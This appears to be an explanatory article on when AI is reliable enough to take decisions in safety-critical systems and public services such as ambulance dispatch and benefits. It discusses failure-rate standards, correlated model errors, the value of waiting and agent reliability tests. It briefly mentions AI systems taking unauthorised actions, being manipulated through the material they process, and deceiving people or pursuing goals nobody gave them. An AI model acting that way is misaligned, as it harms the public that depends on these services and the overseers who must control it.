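# Risks of automating safety-critical systems and public services before AI is reliable enough

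## Safety-critical systems, public services and what counts as reliable

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can physically harm people, property or the environment, such as an airliner's flight controls. A public service is one that a population depends on and mostly cannot replace, such as the benefit payment that covers a disabled person's rent. Both now use artificial intelligence (AI), chiefly machine learning, in which a program learns its behaviour from example data instead of following rules written by a programmer. How much such a program can safely decide depends on how reliable it is, and engineers use "reliable" in a stricter sense than people do in ordinary speech.

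Safety-critical systems and public services overlap. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study by the US National Academies, which advise on science, engineering and medicine, covers power grids, water treatment and emergency call systems such as 911, all of which are also public services. A private car's brakes are safety-critical but not a public service. A computer that decides benefit claims performs a public service, and a wrong refusal injures nobody directly, though it can leave a person without food or medicine. The National Academies exclude fairness and economic harm from their definition of safety but add that both deserve urgent attention. This limit is sensible for engineers who have to count failures, but it leaves welfare administration without the methods those engineers have developed.

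Economists use the term "public good" more narrowly, for something that nobody can be excluded from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A flood barrier meets this definition, but most of the services discussed here do not. A utility can disconnect a house from the water main, an ambulance on its way to one address is not available for another, and a benefit office routinely excludes people. When a flood barrier fails, everyone behind it is affected and knows it, whereas a service that can turn away one person can do so wrongly without anyone else noticing.

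### Four levels of delegation

The level of delegation is how much the machine decides. For example, when a caller tells an ambulance dispatch desk that his father has collapsed, software might listen to the call, estimate its urgency and pick a vehicle.

If the software only advises, it shows "probable cardiac arrest" and the nearest free ambulance, and the dispatcher decides what to do and sends the vehicle herself. When the software is wrong, she can check it against her own understanding of the call, and when it crashes, she can keep working.

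If the software acts only after approval, it fills in the whole order, but no ambulance moves until the dispatcher presses a key. She now checks decisions instead of making them, which introduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. If she is busy and overlooks an order, the ambulance is delayed.

If the software acts by default, it sends each ambulance order after, say, ten seconds unless the dispatcher cancels it. She may check every order on a quiet afternoon, but after a motorway pile-up she will check only a few, and the software's mistakes will go out uncorrected just when ambulances are scarce.

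If the software acts alone, nobody at the desk sees the order before it takes effect. The crew, a complaint or a later audit reveals mistakes. The service then needs a fallback, meaning the people, equipment and procedures that can take over when the automated system fails. It has to keep those people in practice even though they have little to do on most days.

One dispatch desk can mix these levels. Software might transcribe calls on its own but only advise on how urgent they are. It might also send ambulances without approval but need approval to move a call to the back of the queue. That split is sensible because a needless trip usually does less harm than a missed one. A service can also try the software in shadow mode first, running it on live calls without acting on its output.

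### Capability and reliability

Capability is what a system can do at its best or on average. Reliability is how consistently it does its task under real conditions, and how foreseeable and harmful its failures are. A single accuracy score mostly measures capability.

Two programs can be equally accurate even though only one is easy to make safe. Suppose that two dispatch programs each handle 1,000 calls a day and get 990 of them right. The first program's errors are random, so dispatchers have to review all 1,000 calls to catch them. The second program's errors all occur among the 30 calls a day that come over very poor phone lines, so dispatchers only have to review those 30. The service can also exclude calls over very poor lines from the second program's operating limits, which are the conditions a system was built and tested for and outside which it must hand over or stop.

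The arrangement works only if the software can recognise a poor line and poor lines remain the only source of trouble. A new phone network or a crowd of foreign visitors could make it fail. Engineers call this distribution shift, meaning a difference between the data a system learned from and the situations in which it is used.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, turn the distinction into measurements for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. They borrow four properties from aviation, nuclear power and other safety engineering: consistency, robustness when conditions change, predictability of failure, and limits on the harm from failures. To measure consistency of outcome, they run each task several times, take the share of successes *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average over all tasks. A program with a 99% chance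 of success on every task scores about 0.96, while one that always succeeds on 99% of tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1. At 80% accuracy, the same two patterns score 0.36 and 1. A program that always fails also scores 1, so the measure is useful only alongside an accuracy figure.

Predictability depends largely on calibration, the agreement between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a calibrated dispatch program claims 80% confidence, it is right about 80% of the time, so the service can set a confidence threshold below which a person takes the call. Rabanser and colleagues leave harm out of their overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%. They also argue that better capability does not by itself bring better reliability, and their tests of 15 models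 support this.

### The failure rates that engineers demand

A failure rate is the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation or per demand (an occasion when the system has to act), and the choice of unit greatly changes the figure.

Civil aviation usually measures failure rates per flight hour. The target for any catastrophic failure is no more than one occurrence in a billion flight hours (10⁻⁹ per hour), or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2022), a draft circular from the US aviation regulator, defines this rate as the predicted number of occurrences over the operating life of all aircraft of a type, divided by the total hours those aircraft will fly. For a failure that matters only in one phase of flight, the FAA asks for the probability per flight instead.

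Most other industries that rely on electronic safety equipment work from IEC 61508, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It grades each safety function (for example, "close the valve when the pressure is too high") by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights at a junction might need SIL 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls SIL 4. According to HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, each level has a per-demand form for functions that have to act at most once a year and a per-hour form for those that act more often or continuously.

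| Level | Probability of failure per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ (1 in 100 to 1 in 10) | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² (1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100) | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ (1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000) | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ (1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000) | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These bands appear in the IEC's 1997 draft of the standard's first part. *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group called the 61508 Association, gives the same per-demand bands for the current 2010 edition, and a chart by the instrument maker PR electronics matches both columns. Some summaries get SIL 4 wrong. Rabanser and colleagues put it below 10⁻⁵, and HSE gives 10⁻⁶ as the lowest per-demand figure anyone may claim, whereas the standard gives 10⁻⁵.

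The dispatch desk shows why an error rate needs a unit. The desk takes 1,000 calls a day, so its software acts continuously and the per-hour column applies. An error on 1 call in 100 is then about 0.4 errors an hour. Even if only one error in a hundred endangers a patient, dangerous errors would occur about 400 times as often as SIL 1 allows. Read as a per-demand rate, the same 1 in 100 would fall on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

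The National Academies draw a starker contrast, between a 97.0% score on a well-known image-recognition test and the 10⁻⁹ failure rate they describe as a common baseline for safety-critical systems. The comparison is loose, because the test counts errors per picture and many misread pictures do no harm in a moving car, whose camera takes another a fraction of a second later. Even so, the National Academies are right to conclude that machine learning alone will not close a gap that large. Designers have to reach the target with the system as a whole, by adding radar, fault detection or a rule that hands over control when the program is unsure.

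People do not reach these rates either. HSE assumes that an operator responding to an alarm fails to take the right action about once in 10 times, or at best once in 100 if the employer has taken exceptional care over alarms and training. A human check therefore counts as reducing risk about tenfold, perhaps a hundredfold. These figures are for responding to alarms, which is a different task from checking a plausible-looking recommendation.

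IEC 61508 is hard to apply to machine learning for two reasons. First, its numerical targets describe random hardware failures, whereas design faults, including those in software, are systematic, meaning they exist in every copy and appear whenever the right conditions arise. The IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), a draft of the third edition, states that nobody can in general put a probability on such failures. It lets a manufacturer claim the target if the development process has met all the standard's requirements. Second, a SIL for software therefore largely describes how people built it, and a machine-learning program fits that process badly because it has no written specification for each function. The draft sorts AI into three classes. It allows the first, allows the second only with extra requirements from another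 document, and for the third applies SILs only to the hardware that runs the program. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date for the finished edition.

The other difficulty is common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several supposedly separate parts or sites at once. Engineers often meet a reliability target by installing two of the same component. The 61508 Association gives the example of a pair of shut-off valves, assuming that one in ten dangerous failures disables both. By its formulas, a single valve would fail about once in 105 demands and the pair about once in 950. If the valves were fully independent, the pair would fail near once in 8,000 demands, so shared faults account for nine-tenths of the remaining risk. For this reason, the IEC treats two systems as independent only if they use different methods and different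 technology and share no power supply or maintenance procedure, unless an analysis shows that they are independent enough without meeting those conditions. Two copies of one AI model would not meet them, because both use the same method and technology.

### Where the targets come from

All these figures are based on a tolerable risk, the level of risk that a society accepts in a given setting. The National Academies say that engineers, companies, regulators and the public arrive at this level through dialogue, and that it differs between civilian and military use of the same aircraft. Safety engineers then write a safety case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show the system is safe enough for a stated use. Proving a rate as low as 10⁻⁹ is a separate problem.

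The aviation figure comes from an objective of less than one accident in 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together, according to the International Federation of Airworthiness. If a large aircraft is assumed to have 100 different failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, an equal share of that allowance is one in a billion hours for each. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* reaches the same number from another draft of the FAA circular, under which any one system had to have less than a 1-in-100 chance of causing a catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. The 100 is a round assumption, not a count from a real aircraft. The target has lasted because it began from an accident rate that people could observe and wanted to improve. Based on figures the National Academies cite for 2022, a person who took one jet flight every day would expect a fatal accident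 after about 25,000 years.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, a guide by a maker of industrial controls, calculates how often equipment under IEC 61508 may fail by dividing the accident rate people will tolerate by the rate at which the dangerous situation arises. If pressure in a tank runs too high once in ten years, and the community will tolerate a burst tank once in 20,000 years, the shut-off may fail once in every 2,000 times it is needed, which is safety integrity level (SIL) 3. The standard does not prescribe the tolerable rate or the SIL for any particular function.

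The same division would work for welfare. An agency that decides a million claims a year with 99% accuracy makes 10,000 wrong decisions. Reducing that to ten would require an error rate of 1 in 100,000, but there is no agreement on how many wrong decisions are tolerable. A benefit office can wrongly refuse people or wrongly pay them, and how to weigh these errors is a political choice that doesn't arise with air crashes, which have no opposite error that anyone would prefer. The harm also varies, since a late payment may annoy one household and get another evicted. There is no dependable record of past errors to start from, because people who are wrongly refused may never appeal. Existing standards also don't extend this far. The IEC draft is mainly about the safety of people and the environment, and although it allows for serious economic consequences, the use it suggests there is protecting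 equipment or products.

As of October 2026, AI acts alone in some of these settings and advises in most. Waymo's driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, within areas the company has chosen. In hospitals AI mostly advises, such as by marking a suspicious spot on a scan for a radiologist, though some programs that screen for diabetic eye disease give a result without a specialist's reading. Air traffic controllers still issue clearances to pilots themselves. Automatic protection systems have acted alone in power stations and waterworks for decades, but they mostly follow fixed logic, and machine learning there is more often used to forecast demand and spot faults. At emergency call desks, AI mainly transcribes, translates and prompts call handlers. Benefit offices use AI largely to sort and flag claims, alongside older rule-based programs that in some countries decide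 routine cases without an official.

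## The case for waiting and the cost of waiting

Since AI already advises in most of these services, their operators now have to decide how soon to let it act. People who urge them to hold back usually accept that AI may one day be reliable enough, and argue only about timing. Their case comes down to five premises and a conclusion:

1. People who depend on a shared service cannot go elsewhere when it gets worse.
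2. When many offices use the same model, one error can reach all of them at once.
3. The staff and equipment that could take over from a failed model decay once nobody uses them.
4. The organisation that adopts the model keeps the savings, while the public bears the rare disaster.
5. Nobody yet knows whether the model is reliable enough, and waiting would reveal this more cheaply than a wrong decision would.
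6. So the organisation should leave decisions to people until tests have shown that the model is reliable enough.

Premises 1 to 4 explain why a mistake would be harmful. Premise 5 has to show that waiting would prevent the mistake, and it is the most disputable premise.

### Users who cannot leave

A tenant whose housing payment stops can't apply to a competing agency, so the agency can run faulty software for years without losing customers as a bad restaurant would. Complaints, courts and elections put some pressure on it, but they work slowly. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, describe Brian Russell, whose case was among more than 20,000 that Michigan's MIDAS software falsely flagged for unemployment fraud. He filed for bankruptcy, and the state took two years to clear him.

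However, people can't leave a bad service run by humans either. A caller who waits 20 minutes for an overworked dispatcher has no other number to ring. The lack of an alternative makes errors more serious whether a person or software causes them, but it isn't a reason to prefer people over software.

### One model in a thousand offices

Suppose a country has 1,000 benefit offices, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. If the offices fail independently, about 10 fail each year. If they all run on one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere, the average is still 10 a year, but all 1,000 offices fail together about once in 100 years and none fail in the other years.

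The number of failures in a year varies more around that average when all the offices use one model than when they fail independently. For independent offices, the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the average, is √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 3. For offices on one model, it is 1,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 99. Most real cases lie in between. If the failures of any two offices have a correlation of *ρ*, the standard deviation for independent offices is multiplied by √(1 + 999*ρ), so a correlation of only 0.1 raises it from 3 to about 32.

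This matters because neighbouring offices can take over the work of only a limited number of failed ones, say 30. If offices fail independently, the chance of more than 30 failing in a year is below one in a million, so almost everyone gets served. With the shared model, one year in 100 leaves 970 offices without cover, an average of 9.7 a year. Even a shared model that failed only a tenth as often would leave an average of about one office a year without cover.

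Human offices are not fully independent either, because they follow the same law and manual, and a badly written instruction can mislead all of them. A shared model also has advantages, since one repair fixes every office and a crash in 1,000 places is hard to overlook. But a model can wrongly refuse one kind of claimant without crashing, and the same person then gets the same wrong answer at every office. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, 2022) calls this pattern outcome homogenization. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased this homogenization. Sharing a foundation model, a general model that users adapt to their own tasks, had mixed effects, depending on how users adapted it.

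A shared model may make decisions worse overall even if it is better than what each office had before. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that when many decision-makers adopt the same algorithm, their decisions as a group can get worse even though the algorithm is more accurate for each one alone. Their proof concerns choosing among candidates, as employers do, so it applies more directly to allocating scarce places than to dispatching ambulances.

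Buying models from several suppliers helps less than one might expect, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing among the three wrong options. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. As models improve, their errors may therefore become rarer but harder for a second model to catch.

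Shared errors also weaken a majority vote. If errors were independent, 15 models that were each right three times in four would produce a correct majority about 98% of the time, but when models tend to make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong more often. Exam questions differ from benefit claims, but an agency that plans to check one model with another should measure how often both make the same mistake.

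Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which 20 employers each interview the top quarter of applicants. If employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any careful employer would reject, so the gap overstates how many were rejected by mistake. Still, a claimant who appeals a decision by one supplier's model to another supplier's model has less chance of a different result than the change of supplier suggests.

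### Who saves and who pays

Suppose an agency saves $2 million a year by replacing staff with software that has a 1% chance each year of a failure costing the public $500 million. The expected loss is $5 million a year, which exceeds the savings by $3 million. Yet a director who serves for five years has about a 95% chance of leaving before a failure occurs, and by then she will have saved the agency $10 million. Competitive pressure can make such savings even harder to turn down.

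In the opinion piece *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice*, Bhardwaj, a management scholar at the University of Bath, argues that the more AI a government builds into its services, the more indispensable the supplier becomes and the harder it is to regulate.

This premise is weaker for public bodies than for companies, because a public agency's savings belong to taxpayers and might pay for more ambulances. Some officials also have an incentive to delay. An official who approves software that kills someone will face an inquiry, but one who blocks software that would have saved someone probably won't, because nobody can name the person who would have lived. A cost-cutting agency is more likely to move too fast, while a safety regulator is more likely to move too slowly.

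Automation becomes harder to reverse, and its failures do more damage, as the people who could take over leave or lose practice. An agency that keeps trained caseworkers on standby pays for them every year and appears to get nothing for the money in any year without a failure. If it lets them go, it can still rehire most of them after a month. After five years they have other jobs, the remaining staff are out of practice, and switching off the software would leave claims unpaid while the agency trained replacements. The agency can prevent this by having staff keep handling some of the live cases, but that reduces the savings.

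### What waiting is worth

Economists first studied the value of waiting in decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about environmental damage is a reason for more caution when the damage is irreversible. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forest. He proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind risk. Planners who wait can still build the road next year, when they know more, but they can't restore the forest once they have felled it.

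According to the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, this value of waiting depends on uncertainty, a step that is hard to reverse, and a chance to learn more. The idea also applies beyond forests. Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that Dixit and Pindyck found a similar value in postponing business investments.

For example, suppose that a city is thinking of letting a program dispatch all its ambulances. There is a 60% chance that the program is sound, which would bring a gain of 100, and a 40% chance that it has a hidden fault, which would bring a loss of 120. The units could be lives or millions of dollars. The city has three options:

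- **Deploy now, with no way back.** The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12.
- **Wait and learn.** If tests find the program sound, the city deploys it late and loses a tenth of the gain. If they find a fault, it doesn't deploy. The expected value is 0.6 × 90 = 54.
- **Run a trial that it can undo.** If the fault appears, the city goes back to its dispatchers at a cost of 10. The expected value is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 10 = 56.

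A planner who looks only at the average outcome would deploy for a gain of 12, although waiting is worth 42 more. The ranking of the options depends on the numbers assumed. If the city were more than about 92% sure that the program was sound, deploying at once would be worth more than waiting. If undoing the trial meant a loss of more than 15, waiting would be worth more than the trial. A city that starts a trial should therefore keep its dispatchers, so that the trial is easier to undo.

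The example also assumes that either waiting or running the trial would certainly reveal the fault. The table does not make that assumption. If the fault stays hidden, the city ends up with the faulty program and loses 120.

| Chance that the fault comes to light in time | Deploy now | Wait | Trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| 50% | 12 | 30 | 34 |
| 100% | 12 | 54 | 56 |

Waiting without learning anything is therefore the worst choice, since the city gives up a tenth of the gain and still runs the same risk later. The trial is worth slightly more than waiting when both are equally likely to reveal the fault, but often they are not. If waiting were certain to reveal the fault, the trial would be worth more only if it had a better than 95% chance of revealing it.

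Some faults are easier to find in a trial than others. If the program sends ambulances to the wrong addresses, crews will report it within hours. If the fault appears only in conditions that occur on one day in 1,000, a 90-day trial has about a 9% chance of including such a day, so the trial is worth about 16, hardly more than deploying without one. Some faults can stay hidden however long the trial lasts. If a benefit program wrongly refuses people with irregular incomes and they give up, the records look the same as if those people had been ineligible.

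*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, from the research institute Resources for the Future, finds that the case for keeping options open holds widely but can fail when people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later. A town with nobody to answer its emergency calls may be in that position, which would favour automating sooner.

### The people whom waiting harms

Human-run services also injure and kill people. *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, a 2017 article from the US research institute RAND, reports that more than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016 and attributes more than 90% of crashes to human error. Software makes errors too, so it will not prevent all of those crashes, but it doesn't get drunk or fall asleep. The argument against waiting is that anyone who delays a safer system is also responsible for deaths, even though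 nobody can identify the victims.

Many services also lack staff, so an automated system should be compared with the service people actually get. Suppose a dispatch desk receives 1,000 calls a day. Its dispatchers seriously mishandle 10, and another 40 callers hang up because nobody answers. A program that answers every call and mishandles 20 makes twice as many errors as the dispatchers, so it would look worse in a test that compared only answered calls, but it fails 20 callers a day instead of 50.

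However, a staff shortage doesn't always require software that acts alone. In *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, Cummings (2021) notes a global pilot shortage and describes a robotic arm that helped a pilot with routine tasks. She suggests that such help could free copilots to become captains, with a human still in charge of each aircraft. Similarly, the dispatch desk could let the program take only the calls that nobody else can answer.

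The best-known attempt to put a number on the cost of waiting concerns driverless cars. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe a model that estimates road deaths each year with and without such cars. The user has to supply the assumptions, including how much people drive, how fast they adopt the cars, how safe the cars are at first and how quickly they improve. The model doesn't predict any of these. RAND's article sets out two of the scenarios:

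| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The early cars start only slightly better than people but become about 90% safer by 2035, five years before the late cars reach the road. This reflects Kalra and Groves's view that cars improve faster when more of them are driving. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 scenarios, and in the short term in most of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, waiting until cars were 75% better than human drivers, rather than nearly perfect, also led to more deaths in the long term under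 every combination of conditions.

These results come from a model, and nobody could buy such a car in 2020. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a driverless-vehicle company, and stated that neither he nor his employers had influenced the work. The more important limit is that Kalra and Groves assume the early cars are better than human drivers. In the ambulance example, this would mean that the city already knows the program is sound and would learn nothing by waiting. Kalra and Groves make a strong case against withholding a system that is known to be better until it is almost perfect, but they don't show that a city should deploy one whose safety it cannot yet judge. Kalra said in RAND's article that there was no settled way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety. She also warned that public anger after a crash could halt the whole industry, and concluded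 that the right moment probably lay somewhere between "better than average" and "nearly perfect".

Driverless cars are also easier to withdraw than many automated public services. A company can quickly take its fleet off the road, and people can keep driving their own cars as long as most of them still own one. A benefit agency that has closed its offices can't withdraw its automated system in the same way, because claimants would have no alternative to use.

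### What would end the wait

Some people hold that a system is ready once it does better than the average human. In *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, attributes this view to much of the driverless-car industry, some of whose supporters call deployment a moral duty. The view appeals to people because any further delay leads to more deaths on average. Koopman also sees no reason to wait for a better average once cars do no worse than human drivers overall, but he wants them to meet other conditions too.

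To show why, Koopman imagines that driverless cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a school crossing, hit by a speeding car that has run a red light. Few people would accept that result, despite the large fall in deaths. Koopman therefore sets several minimum requirements and considers a car acceptable only if it meets all of them. One is that the cars must not shift risk onto an identifiable group, such as pedestrians. The same rule would exclude a dispatch program that shortened the average wait for an ambulance but lengthened it for callers with strong accents. However, some people the system could have saved will die while engineers remove the disadvantage, and Koopman offers no way to decide how many such deaths would be too many.

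Cummings doubts that developers can tell when they have met any standard. She uses NASA's technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 (basic principles) to 9 (proven in operation). At level 6 a prototype has worked in a relevant environment, and at level 7 in a realistic one. A driverless car that performs well on dry, well-marked roads in Arizona is only at level 6 if its makers intend to sell it for use in snow. In 2021 she placed driverless cars at level 6. Waymo's taxis have since carried passengers without a driver in several cities, so her rating is out of date for those areas, but not for places where the cars have never driven.

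Cummings's example of the Boeing 737 MAX is closer to what happens when an established service adds AI. The airframe had decades of successful flight behind it, but she puts its new control software at level 5 or 6 and rates the whole aircraft by its least mature part. In the same way, a dispatch desk's good record does not show that a new program will be reliable. She still warns that demanding perfection could forfeit real benefits, and she supports limited uses such as slow shuttles on protected routes. She asks for clear test criteria and substantial human oversight.

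Raji and colleagues question whether the gain exists. They argue that companies, policymakers and even critics of AI tend to assume that deployed systems work, and so debate fairness or misuse before anyone has checked that they do. They selected 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies. Some systems were built for impossible tasks, such as reading character from a face. Others had design faults, broke down in use, or could not do what the seller claimed. Because the selection leaves out systems that worked, it cannot show how common failure is, but it does show that the 60% chance of a sound program in the ambulance example needs evidence behind it. If that chance were 50%, deploying at once would have an expected value of −10.

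Dobbe (2022) suggests in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* that a more reliable model may be the wrong thing to wait for. He draws on the engineer Nancy Leveson, who holds that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. An unreliable program can be safe if the people and equipment around it stop its errors from causing harm, and without those safeguards even a reliable program can be dangerous. The person or machine in control needs a goal that includes the safety limits, the power to act, a way to observe the results, and a correct picture of how the process behaves.

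Dobbe applies this to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud, partly based on a risk-scoring system. The system had no information about what an accusation did to a family, and nothing in the process stopped wrongful accusations. More accurate scores would have spared some families, but the rest would still have lost their homes or gone into debt. His approach is harder to turn into a test than a failure rate, because an operator has to examine a whole organisation. Under this approach, an agency can also use the wait to repair its appeals process, whether or not the model improves.

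All of these positions allow the wait to end. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, reject any time limit, but only for full autonomy, by which they mean a system that can develop its own objectives and operates without responsible human oversight. Most of their 12 arguments concern systems that might deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, which is a different danger from a dispatch program that gets an address wrong. They answer the objection that human involvement slows progress, one of six they consider, by saying that removing people would leave them without a meaningful role. That is a weak answer for a patient waiting for an ambulance. They also want oversight of less autonomous systems, but leave its form to developers and others involved. An operator could therefore accept their position and still let a well-tested program send ambulances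 without approval, provided that people set its goals and could still stop it.

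## Where capable AI systems still fall short

Current AI systems can misjudge situations that were rare in their training data, give different results for the same request, and state high confidence in wrong answers. Often nobody can trace an error to its cause. Outsiders can manipulate AI through the material the systems process, and some systems take unauthorised actions.

The National Academies list four qualities that a machine-learning component would need in a safety-critical system. Uncertainty quantification means the component can measure its uncertainty on each input. Competence modelling means it can detect inputs unlike anything it has learned to handle. Traceability means engineers can trace an error to its cause. Robustness means the component stays accurate under a known range of disturbances. All four are still subjects of research, but they give a rough standard for judging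 a fix.

### The Princeton tests

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University measured several of these faults in 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. All three companies have since released newer models.

Each model worked as an agent on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning, and people typically answer more than 90% correctly. In τ-bench, the agent handles customer service for a simulated airline, including changing bookings and issuing refunds. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used the remaining 26.

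The team ran every task five times under the same conditions. They then tested the agents with five rewordings of each instruction, with faults in the agents' tools, and with changes of format such as "2:00 PM" instead of "14:00". After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the record of the agent's actions for broken rules.

Neither set of tasks involves a power grid or an ambulance, and Rabanser and colleagues say the two cover only a small part of what agents face in practice. They also used only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, for each set, and a different scaffold could change the results. The tests are therefore better for comparing kinds of fault than for estimating how often an agent would fail in a real service.

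### Rare and unfamiliar situations

Engineers usually train a program to make as few errors as possible on average, so rare cases count for little. Suppose a dispatch program learns from 100,000 past calls, and in 10 of them the caller had carbon monoxide poisoning but thought it was flu. If the program misjudges all 10 but gets every other call right, it is still 99.99% accurate. The National Academies conclude that current machine learning components fall short of safety standards partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events.

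AI systems fail in similar ways when conditions change after training, a problem called distribution shift. The National Academies describe a racing drone that learned by trial and error and beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but human champions easily beat such drones on a slightly different track. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a US National Science Foundation workshop, points out that any new patient may differ from the people in a medical system's training data.

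In the Princeton tests, most agents coped well with changed formats and faulty tools. Rabanser and colleagues divided each agent's accuracy under these conditions by its normal accuracy. For most models, this ratio was close to its maximum of 1 on τ-bench and high on GAIA. But the fault test was mild. Faults hit 20% of tool calls, and by the procedure printed in the paper, up to three retries then had a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of clearing each fault, so only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) would have ended in a lasting fault. The tests also left out larger changes, such as a redesigned database.

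Rewording the instructions caused more trouble. GPT-4o rewrote each one as a hurried person might type it, with typos, abbreviations and half-sentences, but kept the meaning. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The team suggests this is because an airline task leaves few ways to go wrong, while slightly misreading an open question can lead to a series of useless searches. Emergency callers also speak in fragments, so a dispatch service should test its software on real calls rather than tidy sentences.

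A program that met the competence requirement would detect an unfamiliar case and hand it over. In the National Academies' example, software that reads X-rays should detect signs of a disease that its training did not cover. But this works only if the training data varied in all the ways that new cases will, and nobody can check that before the program is in use. The National Academies therefore want operators to collect unfamiliar cases and retrain the program on them, which helps later patients but not a patient whose X-ray the program has already misread.

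### Different results from the same request

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and usually picks one partly at random. The Princeton team turned this randomness off wherever a model allowed it, but the results still varied. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how many other requests the server is handling, can change which word is most likely, and one different word can lead to a different plan.

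The consistency formula, (2*p* − 1)², heavily penalises variation between runs. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three out of five scores 0.04.

Testing an inconsistent agent only five times on a task tends to overstate its consistency. An agent with an 80% chance of success will succeed in all five runs about a third of the time and receive a perfect consistency score of 1. Its average score over many such tests would be about 0.49, although its true consistency is 0.36.

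Rabanser and colleagues found low consistency of outcome in every model, and the newest did not reliably improve on both sets of tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model has more ways to solve the same problem. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit. Their costs also varied widely between runs, especially on GAIA.

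Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 gives a consistency score that also covers the agent's actions and costs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 on one set of tasks, where it was 62.8% accurate, and 0.84 on the other, where it was 79.5% accurate. Agents in real use may be less consistent than these tests suggest, because operators sometimes leave the model's randomness on to get better answers.

In a public service, inconsistency means two people with the same circumstances can get different decisions. Given the same customer record and policy, an agent might approve a refund in three runs out of five and refuse it in the other two. A benefit claimant who was refused could reapply with the same papers and succeed by luck, while another would accept the refusal and go without.

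An operator can reduce variation in the software's answers by running it five times on each case and taking the majority answer. If each run is independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But if each run is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right only about 32% of the time, so voting makes the software wrong more often even as its answers become more consistent. The software must also decide five times before it acts, so the method is better suited to assessing benefit claims than to running an agent that changes records as it works.

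### Errors that add up over long tasks

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time may still fail most long tasks. In a 100-step task where errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
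| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

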